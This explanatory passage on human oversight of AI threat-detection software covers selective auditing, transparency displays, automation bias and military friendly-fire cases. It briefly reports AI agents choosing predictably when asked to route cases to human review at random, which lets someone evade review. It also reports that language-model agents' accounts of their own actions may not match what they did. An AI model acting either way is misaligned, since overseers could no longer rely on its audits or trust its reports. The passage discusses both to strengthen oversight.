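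With random checks alone, the depot would have to check 90% of all decisions to let no more than 10% of errors through. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) reduces this work by combining audits with a moving threshold. The basic method checks every decision below the threshold and a random share of those above it. Finding an error above the threshold raises it, and finding one below lowers it slightly.

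Suppose the target is to let 10% of errors through, the spot-check rate is 5% and the step size is 0.01. An error above the threshold raises the threshold by 0.17, and an error below lowers it by 0.001. The increase is much larger to correct for how rarely the spot checks find an error. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors that get through will approach the target, even if the confidence scores are poor.

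The guarantee is useful only after many errors. With these settings, the expected share of errors that escape is certain to be within 10 percentage points of the target only after 1,200 errors. The earlier classifier, which made 50 mistakes per 1,000 objects, would need 24,000 objects to make that many. Only 24 of those mistakes would be missed attackers, and all 24 could be among the 120 errors that the target allows through. The depot would need a separate target for missed attackers, which would take far longer to become useful. Gibbs and colleagues also assume that the auditor is always right, but even the perfect tree-follower in the radar experiment misses 13% of hostile objects.

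Audit results can also determine how much the software may decide alone. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026), human analysts keep the cases for which random audits have not yet provided enough evidence for automation. A depot could apply the same rule to each range of probabilities, letting the software dismiss objects only in ranges where the depot has checked enough dismissals.

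The selection has to be random. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) describes tests in which AI agents had to send about 1% of customer requests to a person at random. When the requests had no identifiers, the agents selected none in 384 answers. In another test, they selected 78 in 2,304 answers, and every selection fitted a simple pattern in the request's identifier or number. Someone who knew the pattern and could choose the identifier could avoid review. The depot should use a random number generator instead of asking an agent to choose.

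### Mandatory review of consequential cases

Under mandatory review, every case with serious consequences goes to a person, however confident the software is. This conflicts with the index, which leaves the object at 0.95 to the software. A rule requiring human approval before the depot treats anything as hostile would send that object to a person.

Suppose there are 100 such objects, of which 95 are hostile and 5 are harmless. The software calls all of them hostile and makes five false alarms, for a penalty of 40. A person with the best-case rates would avoid nearly all of those false alarms but miss about 12 hostile objects, for a penalty of about 150. The index favours the software because missing 12 hostile objects carries a larger penalty than raising five false alarms. Someone mainly concerned about treating harmless objects as hostile would prefer the person.

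As with threat levels, the cost of a false alarm depends on the response that follows. If that cost rises above about 31 and a miss still costs 12, the machine should use the index to refer the object at 0.95 too. At a false-alarm cost of 100, that object's index is 3.3, almost as high as that of the most uncertain object under the original costs. The depot should therefore calculate the index separately for each action that the label could trigger.

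If the managers want a person to be responsible for the decision, or if the law requires it, human approval is mandatory whatever the expected cost. The software can then use the index only to choose what the person reviews in the time that remains. In the batch of fifteen, the supervisor would review the five objects at 0.95 first and then the five at 0.4. The expected cost would be 14.7, compared with 8.4 for the choice of ten that minimizes it. The difference is about half the cost of one miss, which some managers would accept to keep human approval.

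Much of that loss comes from letting the person's fresh judgement replace the software's evidence. If the software puts the probability that an object is hostile at 0.95 and she calls it harmless, the probability falls only to about 0.72, assuming that her errors are independent of the software's. That is still well above 0.4, the point at which calling it hostile starts to have the lower expected loss. Her disagreement therefore justifies a closer look, but not dismissing the object. If she agrees that it is hostile, the probability rises to 0.997.

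She could use both sources of evidence by judging the case herself before seeing the software's judgement, as participants did in an aircraft-identification experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes another approach, in which a person decides every case and the software chooses only which information to show.

Mandatory review also needs a limit on which decisions count as consequential. If it covers every hostile label and a swarm of twenty decoys arrives, the supervisor has six seconds for each decoy and no time for the uncertain boats. Dismissing a target can also have serious consequences, as with the swapped hostile boat. The depot could require approval for any action that might injure someone, and let the software send guards for a closer look without approval.

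## What the display should tell the operator

A supervisor who has ten seconds to approve an alert needs enough information to judge it, but no more than she can read in that time. The message "boat 3: alert the guards" gives her little to judge with, while a full list of what the software used may take so long to read that the boat reaches the jetty before she decides.

Transparency is how much the interface shows of an agent's actions, reasoning, predictions and uncertainty. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a US Army Research Laboratory report, notes that some researchers apply the word to the system and others to the operator's understanding. The two can differ, for example when an operator doesn't read an explanation on the screen.

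### One alert at three levels

Many of the experiments use the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. Its three levels are modelled on the three parts of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and predicting). Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed action. Level 2 adds the agent's reasoning, including constraints and trade-offs. Level 3 adds the predicted outcome and its uncertainty.

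Suppose the depot's software recommends alerting the guards about one of the four boats. Each level adds a line to the alert:

| Level | What the supervisor reads |
|---|---|
| 1. What the agent is doing | Boat 3: alert the guards. Drone 2 is following it. |
| 2. Why | It turned towards the fuel jetty a minute ago and has not answered two radio calls. |
| 3. What it expects, and how sure it is | It should reach the jetty in 70 to 95 seconds. Chance that it is hostile: 55%. It passed close to boat 1, and there is a 25% chance that the two tracks are swapped. |

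Because the alert includes reasons, the operator can compare it with information the software doesn't have, such as a call from the harbour office about a supply boat with a broken radio. She learns from the last line that she has time for one look through the camera and should use it to identify the boat.

An alert does not always need all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggested that an operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and the expected result. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence science agency, Bhaskara (2017) pointed out that nobody had tested this.

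### An agent that was wrong three times in eight

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a backup. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the recommended plan was wrong because the agent had not accounted for outside information such as the commander's intentions.

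The simplest display showed only the plans. The next added reasons, in a text box and a wheel-shaped chart of factors such as speed and coverage. The fullest display also marked what the agent was unsure of, for example how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. Bhaskara reports these results, with the figures for the simplest display worked out from the reported gains:

| Display | Accepted the agent's plan when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong |
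|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Reasons helped people accept good plans and reject bad ones. Information about uncertainty helped them reject bad plans but made no significant difference to whether they accepted good ones.

Because the agent's plan was right in five of every eight cases, these rates mean that participants chose correctly about 68% of the time when they saw only the plans, 80% when they also saw the reasons, and 86% when they saw the uncertainty as well. Accepting every recommendation would have been right 62.5% of the time, so people who saw only the plans did only slightly better than that.

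Neither workload nor response time increased. Participants trusted the agent's recommendations more with the fullest display than with the simplest. But the information in the explanations was always accurate, and participants who rejected a plan had another one ready, neither of which a depot supervisor can count on.

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, tested a similar agent that helped people defend a base with several types of unmanned vehicle. The first of three conditions showed a map with vehicle positions and proposed routes, the second added the agent's reasons, and the third also added uncertainty. With more transparency, participants performed better and their trust matched the agent's accuracy more closely. Participants did not report significantly more workload, but they took longer to respond. Designers should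 therefore allow for the possibility that explanations slow operators down, although Mercado and colleagues' results might suggest that they don't.

### When an extra fact made people less careful

Wright and colleagues studied RoboLeader, an agent that helped one person guide a convoy of one crewed and two unmanned vehicles through a simulated city. Over three missions it suggested 18 route changes, of which 6 were wrong. Participants could recognise the wrong ones from their commander's messages, for example, when the commander reported that a hazard on the original route had cleared. They also had to watch camera feeds for threats.

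The first experiment had 60 participants in three groups of 20. One group saw only the suggestion, one also saw a reason such as dense fog, and one saw the reason and how many hours old the report was.

| Display | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | Trust score (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 58.6 |
| With a reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 54.4 |
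| With a reason and its age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 61.6 |

People accepted almost two-thirds fewer wrong suggestions when they were given a reason. Adding the report's age undid most of that improvement. The differences in how many right suggestions people rejected could be due to chance.

Wright and colleagues treat accepting a wrong suggestion as a sign of complacency, although some participants may have thought hard and still got it wrong. They suggest that showing the age of the information encouraged complacency because its meaning was ambiguous. This explanation is more plausible than information overload, since the age added only a few words. A participant who read that a report of fog was four hours old had to work out whether the fog still mattered, and could avoid the question by accepting the agent's suggestion.

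The display that led to the fewest wrong acceptances also got the lowest scores for trust and usability, though the difference in trust was significant only in comparison with the group who saw the report's age. A depot should choose a display by counting the mistakes supervisors make with it, because asking them which one they like could lead to the wrong choice.

In a second experiment, participants received information about hazards on both the original route and the suggested one. Giving reasons then had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. Showing the report's age still seemed to encourage complacency, as participants performed worse and decided faster. Reasons may help most when they contain information operators cannot see for themselves.

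### Why the findings conflict

Bhaskara reviewed five studies of transparency and found no clear answer on how much information to show, partly because researchers added different kinds of information and called them all higher transparency. Selkowitz and colleagues, in a ground robot experiment covered by the review, added predictions before uncertainty. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, had 45 students monitor a similar robot and added predictions and uncertainty together.

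| Experiment | Last item added | Effect on decisions or awareness | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Uncertainty | People rejected more wrong plans | Higher than with plans only |
| Wright and colleagues, first experiment | Age of the report | People accepted more wrong suggestions | Higher than with the reason alone |
| Selkowitz and colleagues | Uncertainty | The gain in awareness from predictions was no longer significant | The gain from predictions was no longer significant |
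| Boyce and colleagues | Predictions and uncertainty | No significant difference in awareness | Rose only in the group that saw reasons without them |

Information about uncertainty may have helped in Mercado and colleagues' experiment because it bore directly on a choice between two plans. Participants in Selkowitz and colleagues' study monitored a robot and answered questions, so they had no recommendation to reject. This explanation fits the results, but the tasks and displays differed in too many ways to confirm it.

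Workload did not increase significantly in any of these four experiments, but Bhaskara notes that researchers had yet to establish whether time pressure or extra work would cancel the benefits. A depot should display an item only if it could change the supervisor's decision.

### Lists, maps and changes of rank

None of these experiments compared a ranked list with a map, so the choice has to rest on what each can show. The supervisor can use a list to see which object to check next, and a map to see how objects relate to one another, for instance that two boats are about to cross or that a baker's van is driving between two lorries. The depot needs both, and selecting an object on one should highlight it on the other.

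The map can also help explain the agent's reasoning. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) found that controllers judged software agents by whether the agents picked out the right aircraft and made a suitable plan for them. Highlighting the relevant aircraft let controllers check the agent's reasoning against their own. The controllers often decided that the agents fell short of good controlling and adjusted their trust accordingly. At the depot, selecting boat 3 could also highlight boat 1, since the two tracks may be swapped.

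When an object changes rank, the supervisor needs to know why. Suppose a boat's proximity score rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and its intent score from 0.2 to 0.7, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Its threat level rises from 0.26 to 0.58, with 0.12 of the increase coming from proximity and 0.20 from intent. The display could show "up from 8th to 2nd, mainly because it turned towards the jetty". This breakdown is exact for a weighted sum, but a neural network's score is harder to split into contributions from each input.

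When a boat moves up the list only because a colleague changed the scoring weights or the objects above it left the area, the display needs to mark it differently from boats that moved up for other reasons. The list should also stay still while the operator is working on an entry, because she could dismiss the wrong boat if entries move as she clicks. Objects whose scores are too close to separate can share a rank.

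### Marking old and uncertain data

The RoboLeader results suggest that a display shouldn't show the age of data without showing what that age means. "Last seen 20 seconds ago" leaves the supervisor to work out where the boat could be now. If the boat's top speed is 10 metres a second, the display can show a circle with a 200-metre radius around the boat's last known position. If the circle touches the jetty, the boat may already be there.

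Some of the experiments that Bhaskara reviewed used semi-transparent symbols to mark uncertainty. On a threat display, fading a dangerous boat that the drones have lost sight of could make it look unimportant. A dashed outline would mark the uncertainty without making the boat harder to see.

### Grouped alerts and advice on what to do next

When a drone loses its link, five tracks can stop receiving new measurements. If the software sends an alert for each track and the supervisor spends five seconds on each alert, she uses 25 of her 120 seconds. A single alert for the lost link takes five. If any of the five boats was heading for the jetty, the software should still list it separately, because grouping can hide an important threat.

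*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) tested other ways of organising alerts. One person supervised six simulated drones searching a town for missing people. When a drone's image software detected a person with high confidence, the drone stopped and waited for the operator to answer. When confidence was lower, the drone kept searching around the spot and sent an alert that the operator could answer if she had time. The drone dropped the detection if further images did not raise the confidence.

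The researchers also built an agent that advised the operator on what to do next. They recorded people doing the task without help and used the recordings to generate about 1,000 simulated runs. The agent learned from these runs to predict the long-term benefit of each possible action. It displayed the three most promising actions, such as answering a particular alert or changing the confidence needed for a detection. The operator could ignore them.

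Participants completed two 20-minute searches with the agent and two without it. With the agent, they found 20% more targets (p = 0.04) and the drones scanned 26.2% more of the area (p = 0.002). Workload was about the same, at 57.5 with the agent and 58.9 without. The researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement. A two-sided test would double the p-value for targets to about 0.08, so the evidence is stronger that the drones covered more ground than that people found more targets. Most participants worked in technology or studied computer science, and all had some video game experience.

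In an early version, the drones' alerts and the agent's advice appeared in separate tabs. Operators felt pressure to respond to the alerts and often missed important messages from the agent. The researchers then put both in one list with two colours. Operators still handled many alerts that the agent had not suggested, partly because its suggestions took a few seconds to update. At the depot, where the supervisor has about ten seconds for each object, advice that arrives a few seconds late may be useless.

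Offering several options helps only if they differ in a way that matters. Three drone routes to boat 3 take time to compare and give the supervisor little real choice. The display could instead let her choose between alerting the guards now and taking a closer look first. If the look takes 20 seconds and the boat is 80 seconds away, the display can show that she would still have a minute left.

### Letting operators change the priorities

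Sometimes the supervisor agrees with the agent about the facts but disagrees about what matters most. After a warning about intruders on foot, she may want the drones to watch the shore more and the river less. In an experiment by Clare, Cummings and colleagues, adjustable goals improved situation awareness but not mission performance. This is a reason to let supervisors adjust the agent's priorities, but not to expect better mission performance from it.

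Operators may also not use such controls unless something prompts them. Barr and colleagues' participants changed the search settings an average of 2.25 times without the advising agent and 6.75 times with it. Of those 6.75 changes, 4.25 came directly from the agent's advice, so the agent seems to have added to the changes people made on their own initiative without replacing them.

Before the supervisor confirms a new priority, the display should show its consequences, for example "drone 4 moves to the shore, and nobody watches boats 6 and 7 for three minutes". Otherwise she has to make the change, see what happens and perhaps reverse it while the boats keep moving.

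Changing where the drones look is less risky than changing the weights behind the threat levels, because a weight change can make a boat disappear from the screen. Operators should still be able to see the weights, since these affect whether people trust the advice. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers autonomous ships, describes a study whose participants said the variables and weightings behind recommendations were critical to their trust. If the depot allows supervisors to change weights during a shift, the preview should list every object that would disappear.

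### Drawing attention to what the operator missed

The displays described so far give the operator information from the agent. A system can also use information about the operator. Bhaskara describes a 2013 proposal by Lyons that a robot should detect when its operator is tired or distressed and offer to take over more of the work.

*Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) tested a simpler version that tracks where the operator is looking. The 25 participants, mostly students with military training, protected a simulated convoy using three drones. If a participant did not look at an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds, the display drew attention to it with a message, a change of colour or a flashing box. If the participant was already looking at the right place, nothing appeared, which avoided clutter.

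Each participant completed one run with the aid and one without, and the researchers scored each run from 0 to 100. Half of the score came from the convoy's condition at the end, 35% from the time taken and 15% from reporting strikes that came too late to protect it. Scores were higher with the aid overall (p = 0.013), but the order of the runs mattered. Participants who began without the aid scored much higher on their second run, when they had it (p < 0.001), while those who began with the aid scored about the same on both runs (p = 0.77).

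Practice could explain this pattern. If practice and the aid each added ten points, people who received the aid second would improve by twenty. Those who received it first would gain ten points from practice on their second run but lose ten by giving up the aid, so their scores would not change. Averaging the two groups would cancel the effect of practice and leave the aid's true benefit of ten points. But the aid may help only people who already know the task. Jei and colleagues recommend testing the aid on separate groups to determine which explanation is right.

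The aid did not significantly change how quickly people made their first decision after an interruption. For complex decisions, the median time was 7 seconds with it and 11 without, but the times varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. Most participants (88%) did not notice the cues. The researchers take this as a sign that the cues were unobtrusive, but it also makes it harder to be sure that the cues caused the improvement.

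At the depot, an eye tracker could detect that the supervisor had not looked at a high-ranked boat. It would not help with the swapped hostile boat in tenth place, and it cannot show that she understood what she looked at.

### Explanations take time

If the supervisor spends three extra seconds reading an explanation for each of twelve objects, she uses 36 of her 120 seconds. Wright and colleagues found no significant difference in overall decision times between displays. But their simulation paused while participants decided, so their results do not show what would happen while a boat kept approaching.

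The extra time can still be worthwhile if it prevents enough mistakes. At ten seconds per object and the 68% accuracy of Mercado and colleagues' simplest display, the supervisor would get about eight of the twelve objects right. At the 86% accuracy of their fullest display, she could take up to 12.6 seconds per object and get as many right, even counting the objects she did not reach as mistakes. She would therefore get more right with explanations if they took less than about 2.6 seconds each to read. This is a rough guide, because the accuracy figures come from a different task and could fall under pressure.

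The software can save time by explaining only the cases where an explanation might change the decision. Spending three seconds on each of the five most uncertain objects takes 15 seconds instead of 36. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* proposes adjusting the detail, timing and form of explanations to the risk and the operator's state. At the depot, the alert could start with the proposed action and the time left, then give one short reason, with the rest of the explanation available on request. Each item should stay in the same place on the screen so the operator does not have to look for it when she is busiest.

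The display should show at least some of the agent's reasons without waiting for the supervisor to request them. A supervisor who already believes the agent is unlikely to ask, and in the RoboLeader experiment, people who were shown no reasons accepted more than half of the wrong suggestions.

### Explanations can make a mistake more convincing

After the track swap at the depot, the software can describe the hostile boat using the other boat's history, as a "fishing boat, drifting slowly for an hour". The supervisor might have wondered why the boat ranked tenth if the display gave no reason, but this explanation may make her less likely to check, which would add to automation bias.

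The RoboLeader experiment offers some evidence both for and against showing an agent's reasons. The agent's reasons for its wrong suggestions conflicted with what the commander had told participants, and seeing those reasons helped people reject the suggestions. If the reason was fog, for example, they knew which message to compare it with. However, 11 of the 20 people who saw a reason but not how old it was still accepted at least one wrong suggestion. They accepted wrong suggestions in 6.1 seconds on average, compared with 8.0 seconds for people who saw no reason. Some of them may have accepted the reason without thinking further.

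A mistaken explanation is less dangerous when the operator can check it against another source. For the swapped boat, the alert should include a current camera image beside the track's history. If the image shows an empty deck and a fast bow wave, the supervisor can see that the history does not fit. The warning about a possible swap should also appear beside the history, so she knows why the history might be wrong.

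Agents that write their explanations with a language model create a further problem. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) points out that such an agent's account of what it did is another output of the same system. The account may therefore be fluent but fail to describe how the agent reached its recommendation. A depot can reduce this risk by taking the reasons directly from the scores and measurements and keeping a separate log of what the software did.

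The depot should also test how supervisors respond when the explanations are wrong. In an exercise, it could swap two tracks, let the software produce its usual reasons and count how many supervisors dismiss the hostile boat. A comparison group would see the same ranking without the reasons. If supervisors who see the reasons are more likely to dismiss the boat, the explanation is doing harm in that case, even if they say it is helpful.

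## Trusting the machine too much or too little

Even with a clear display, the depot's supervisor may trust the software's advice too much or too little. Automation bias, or relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, can cause two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as the supervisor would if she alerted the guards about a boat the software labeled hostile even though she could see fishing nets on its deck. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software raised no alert, as when the swapped hostile boat sits in tenth place and the supervisor never looks at it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite problem of rejecting automated advice that one should follow.

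A supervisor who follows wrong advice is not necessarily biased. Suppose the software is right about 95% of objects, the supervisor is right about 80%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the software is right 83% of the time. If she has no other evidence and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, she should follow the software, even though it will be wrong in the other 17% of disagreements. Insisting on her own answer would be algorithm aversion. If fog cut the software's accuracy to 60% but didn't affect hers, the software would be right in only 27% of disagreements, and continuing to follow it would be automation bias.

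One bad decision therefore can't show whether a supervisor trusts the software too much. The depot would need a record of many decisions, and would need to know how accurate the software and her own judgement are.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

If the software is wrong about one object in five and each check takes ten seconds, a supervisor who checks everything spends 50 seconds, on average, for each error she could find. If it is wrong about one in a hundred, she spends 1,000 seconds. After a few weeks of finding nothing, she has good reason to check less, and she gets less practice at recognising mistakes.

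*What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This comparison does not show whether people become less careful because the accuracy is high or because it is steady. A system that sometimes performs badly may keep its users alert even if its average accuracy is good.

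More accurate software can leave fewer mistakes overall even if the supervisor catches a smaller share of them. Suppose she catches 70% of the errors when the software is wrong about 20 objects in 100, but only 20% when it is wrong about one in 100. She misses six errors per 100 objects in the first case and 0.8 in the second. But a manager who assumed she would still catch 70% would plan for only 0.3 missed errors per 100 objects, when the true figure is nearly three times as high.

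### Friendly or enemy aircraft?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested reliance on advice with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as tail shape to decide whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. They did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft hidden.

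After each answer, participants received advice and could change their minds, except in about one round in nine, when they got no advice and had to keep their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still undergoing it. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25% in the middle of the scale and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn see this pattern as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. In their interpretation, complete beginners avoid AI advice, people with some knowledge rely on it too much, and the best informed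 use it appropriately.

The results support the curve better than they support this explanation. The researchers counted every changed answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a rate of 25% could reflect too much trust or a sensible response to good advice. The top of the scale is also uncertain because few people were near it, and only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

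### The West Point comparison

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could work out the right answer from the picture, and only when the advice came from the AI.

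| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 9.0% (143) | 3.9% (20) |
| Rejected right advice | 45.1% (718) | 44.4% (229) |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the other group, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The two groups had nearly the same reported rate of rejecting right advice.

These percentages appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, because the number of rounds in the table matches the 1,560 expected from 702 people with five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine. The 9.0% is therefore not the chance that someone follows advice when it is wrong. A separate analysis of only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusted for differences such as age and sex, put that chance at 18.2% for the public (95% confidence interval 15.0–21.3%) and 8.3% for the cadets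 (4.4–12.1%).

The figures for rejecting correct advice have a more serious problem. About half the cadets' rounds, or 258, should have had correct advice, so 229 rejections would mean they rejected it almost 90% of the time. But they could reject correct advice only after giving a wrong answer, which they did in just 23% of rounds. At that rate, correct advice would have contradicted them about 59 times. The researchers counted advice as followed only if a participant switched to it, so the 229 probably includes many rounds in which cadets had already given the correct answer and kept it. The table therefore can't be used to estimate algorithm aversion or to support the researchers' conclusion that aversion was more common than automation bias.

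### Two sets of switching rates

In the paper's summary tables, the public changed their answers in 23% of rounds with advice and the cadets in 14%. These figures cover easy and hard rounds, with advice from either the AI or the human analyst. The text gives 11.6% and 6.5% without defining these rates. Counting rounds without advice as unchanged would lower the public's rate only to about 20%, so it doesn't explain the gap. The text's rates are about half those in the tables, possibly because they count changes in only one direction, such as towards wrong advice, but the paper does not confirm this.

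In both sets, the cadets changed their answers less often than the public. Neither set measures automation bias, because changing an answer can correct a mistake as well as cause one.

Cadets changed their answers at a rate of 0.085 when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 0.046 when it was described as still being tested. The public's rates were almost the same, at 0.117 and 0.114. Kahn and colleagues, who do not define these rates, take the difference between the groups as evidence that the cadets' trust is better calibrated, meaning that it matches the adviser's accuracy more closely.

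However, the experiment varied only the description. Whichever description participants read, the advice was right about half the time, no better than chance. Anyone who could do better than that alone should have ignored it, although nobody told them so. The cadets' reluctance to change their answers was therefore appropriate here, but they might have been just as reluctant with advice that was right 95% of the time, which would have been algorithm aversion.

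### What the comparison shows about training

The public's practice scores make the comparison harder to interpret. With unlimited time and a clear picture, members of the public averaged 52%, about what guessing would produce, while the cadets averaged 77%. Some members of the public may not have understood the task or tried hard. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has good reason to follow an adviser that might be more accurate, so their mistakes are weak evidence of bias. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and still found a difference between the groups, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of ability.

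The groups differed in more than military training. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the public sample, and 59% of the cadets had a background in science or engineering, compared with 36% of the public. The cadets all attended one selective academy, while the public came from nine countries. About 45% of the invited cadets completed the survey, and they may have been more interested in the subject than those who didn't.

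The surveys were also three years apart. The public took part in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and the cadets in 2025, when such tools had been available for more than two years. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because identifying an aircraft from a picture does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is reasonable for the first answer, but the experiment measures how people respond to AI advice, and by 2025 many had seen a chatbot make confidently worded mistakes.

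Cadets are also imperfect stand-ins for officers. Many will become officers, but these cadets had little or no experience running a command post. Horowitz and Kahn point out that fairly junior personnel would do this kind of identification, so enlisted console operators might be a better group to test. Cadets earned 0.1% of their course points for taking part, and a mistake had no consequences. Real danger could make people check more carefully, or make them follow the machine for fear of overruling it.

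On this task, these cadets followed wrong advice less often than this public sample. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove this. Their analysis gives little support to exposure to AI as an explanation, since participants' AI background had no detectable relationship with following wrong advice. West Point could test its training directly by randomly choosing which cadets take a course first, then testing both groups before the second group starts.

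Even that test would not measure errors of omission, which are half the problem, if it used the same task. Participants had to give an answer in every round, so nobody could make such an error by failing to notice an aircraft.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared. Seven minutes later, two missiles from the ship hit the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

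*What is Human in Judgment?* presents this as a case of algorithm aversion, claiming that Aegis, the ship's combat system, correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) does not support that claim. In his review of the findings, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", a task left to people.

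Aegis collected accurate data. Its recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor and sending a Mode III identification signal. The crew had evidence that pointed towards an airliner, although the system did not label the aircraft as one. Crowe noted that an attacker could send the same signal or fly in the corridor to hide its identity.

They labelled it an F-14 fighter because an operator using a separate identification display briefly received a Mode II signal with a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He had set the display to pick up signals at the range of Bandar Abbas, and this setting did not move with the aircraft unless he changed it by hand. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, which would make this a data association error. The F-14 label remained even though the signal never returned.

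A second error followed as the aircraft approached, when a petty officer repeatedly reported that it was descending, although his console would have shown it climbing. The officer responsible for air defence passed this on to the captain without checking his own console. He told investigators that he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. Medical specialists on the investigation suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of one explanation misreads information that contradicts it.

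The crew therefore trusted a brief machine reading too much and then ignored accurate machine data in favour of a colleague's report. Neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion alone describes the case. A supervisor at the depot could make the same two mistakes by accepting a wrong label after a track swap and then missing the camera image that contradicts it.

It is uncertain whether checking the altitude would have saved the airliner. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that this report alone was decisive, because the aircraft was approaching during a battle and had not answered repeated warnings. He wrote that the crew would still have treated it as "unidentified assumed hostile" without the F-14 label. Both men judged that the captain acted reasonably, but they were reviewing the actions of their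 own forces, which is a reason for some caution about that judgement.

### The Patriot incidents

Patriot is a US ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units fired on two coalition aircraft, which the US Army identified as a US Navy F/A-18 and a British Tornado. Three crew members died. In another incident, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery without killing or injuring anyone.

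The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence department, reported that the Patriot system had mistaken friendly aircraft for incoming missiles. It found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators "were trained to trust the system's software". The operators' trust resembles automation bias, but their employer had taught it to them. Kahn and colleagues draw the same distinction, noting that procedures can direct people to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. Training operators to be sceptical will not help much if their orders are to follow the machine.

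The trust had some basis. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But this record covers only missiles, and coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights in the same 30 days. If the software had wrongly classified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles. According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, friendly-fire incidents made up 18% of Patriot's engagements, which is consistent with two aircraft among eleven engagements.

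Operators also had little information they could use to question the software. The board found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and that a battery could be receiving almost no data from other units. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that, according to an Army briefing, Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow everything in the air had weakened.

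The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, but acknowledged that a heavy missile attack would require the automatic design because people might not be able to respond quickly enough. The incidents involved several failures, and the board said the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes. It is therefore unclear from these incidents how much difference more sceptical operators would have made.

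### Remedies and what they cost

Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, write that the most effective designs encourage people to think critically about advice and verify it independently. The depot could do this in several ways, but there is little direct evidence for any of them, and some take time the supervisor does not have.

The operator could judge each object before seeing the software's answer. This would stop the advice from influencing where she looks, and disagreements would show her which objects to examine more closely. Participants in both aircraft experiments answered first, but no comparison group saw the advice first, so the experiments do not show whether the order helps. Both groups still followed some wrong advice, so answering first does not eliminate the problem. The survey also reminded people of their first answer, which may have encouraged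 them to stick to it even when the advice was right.

Comparing the two answers might take three seconds per object, the same as reading an explanation, so the depot should again do this only for the most uncertain objects. The software can pick those out without showing her its label.

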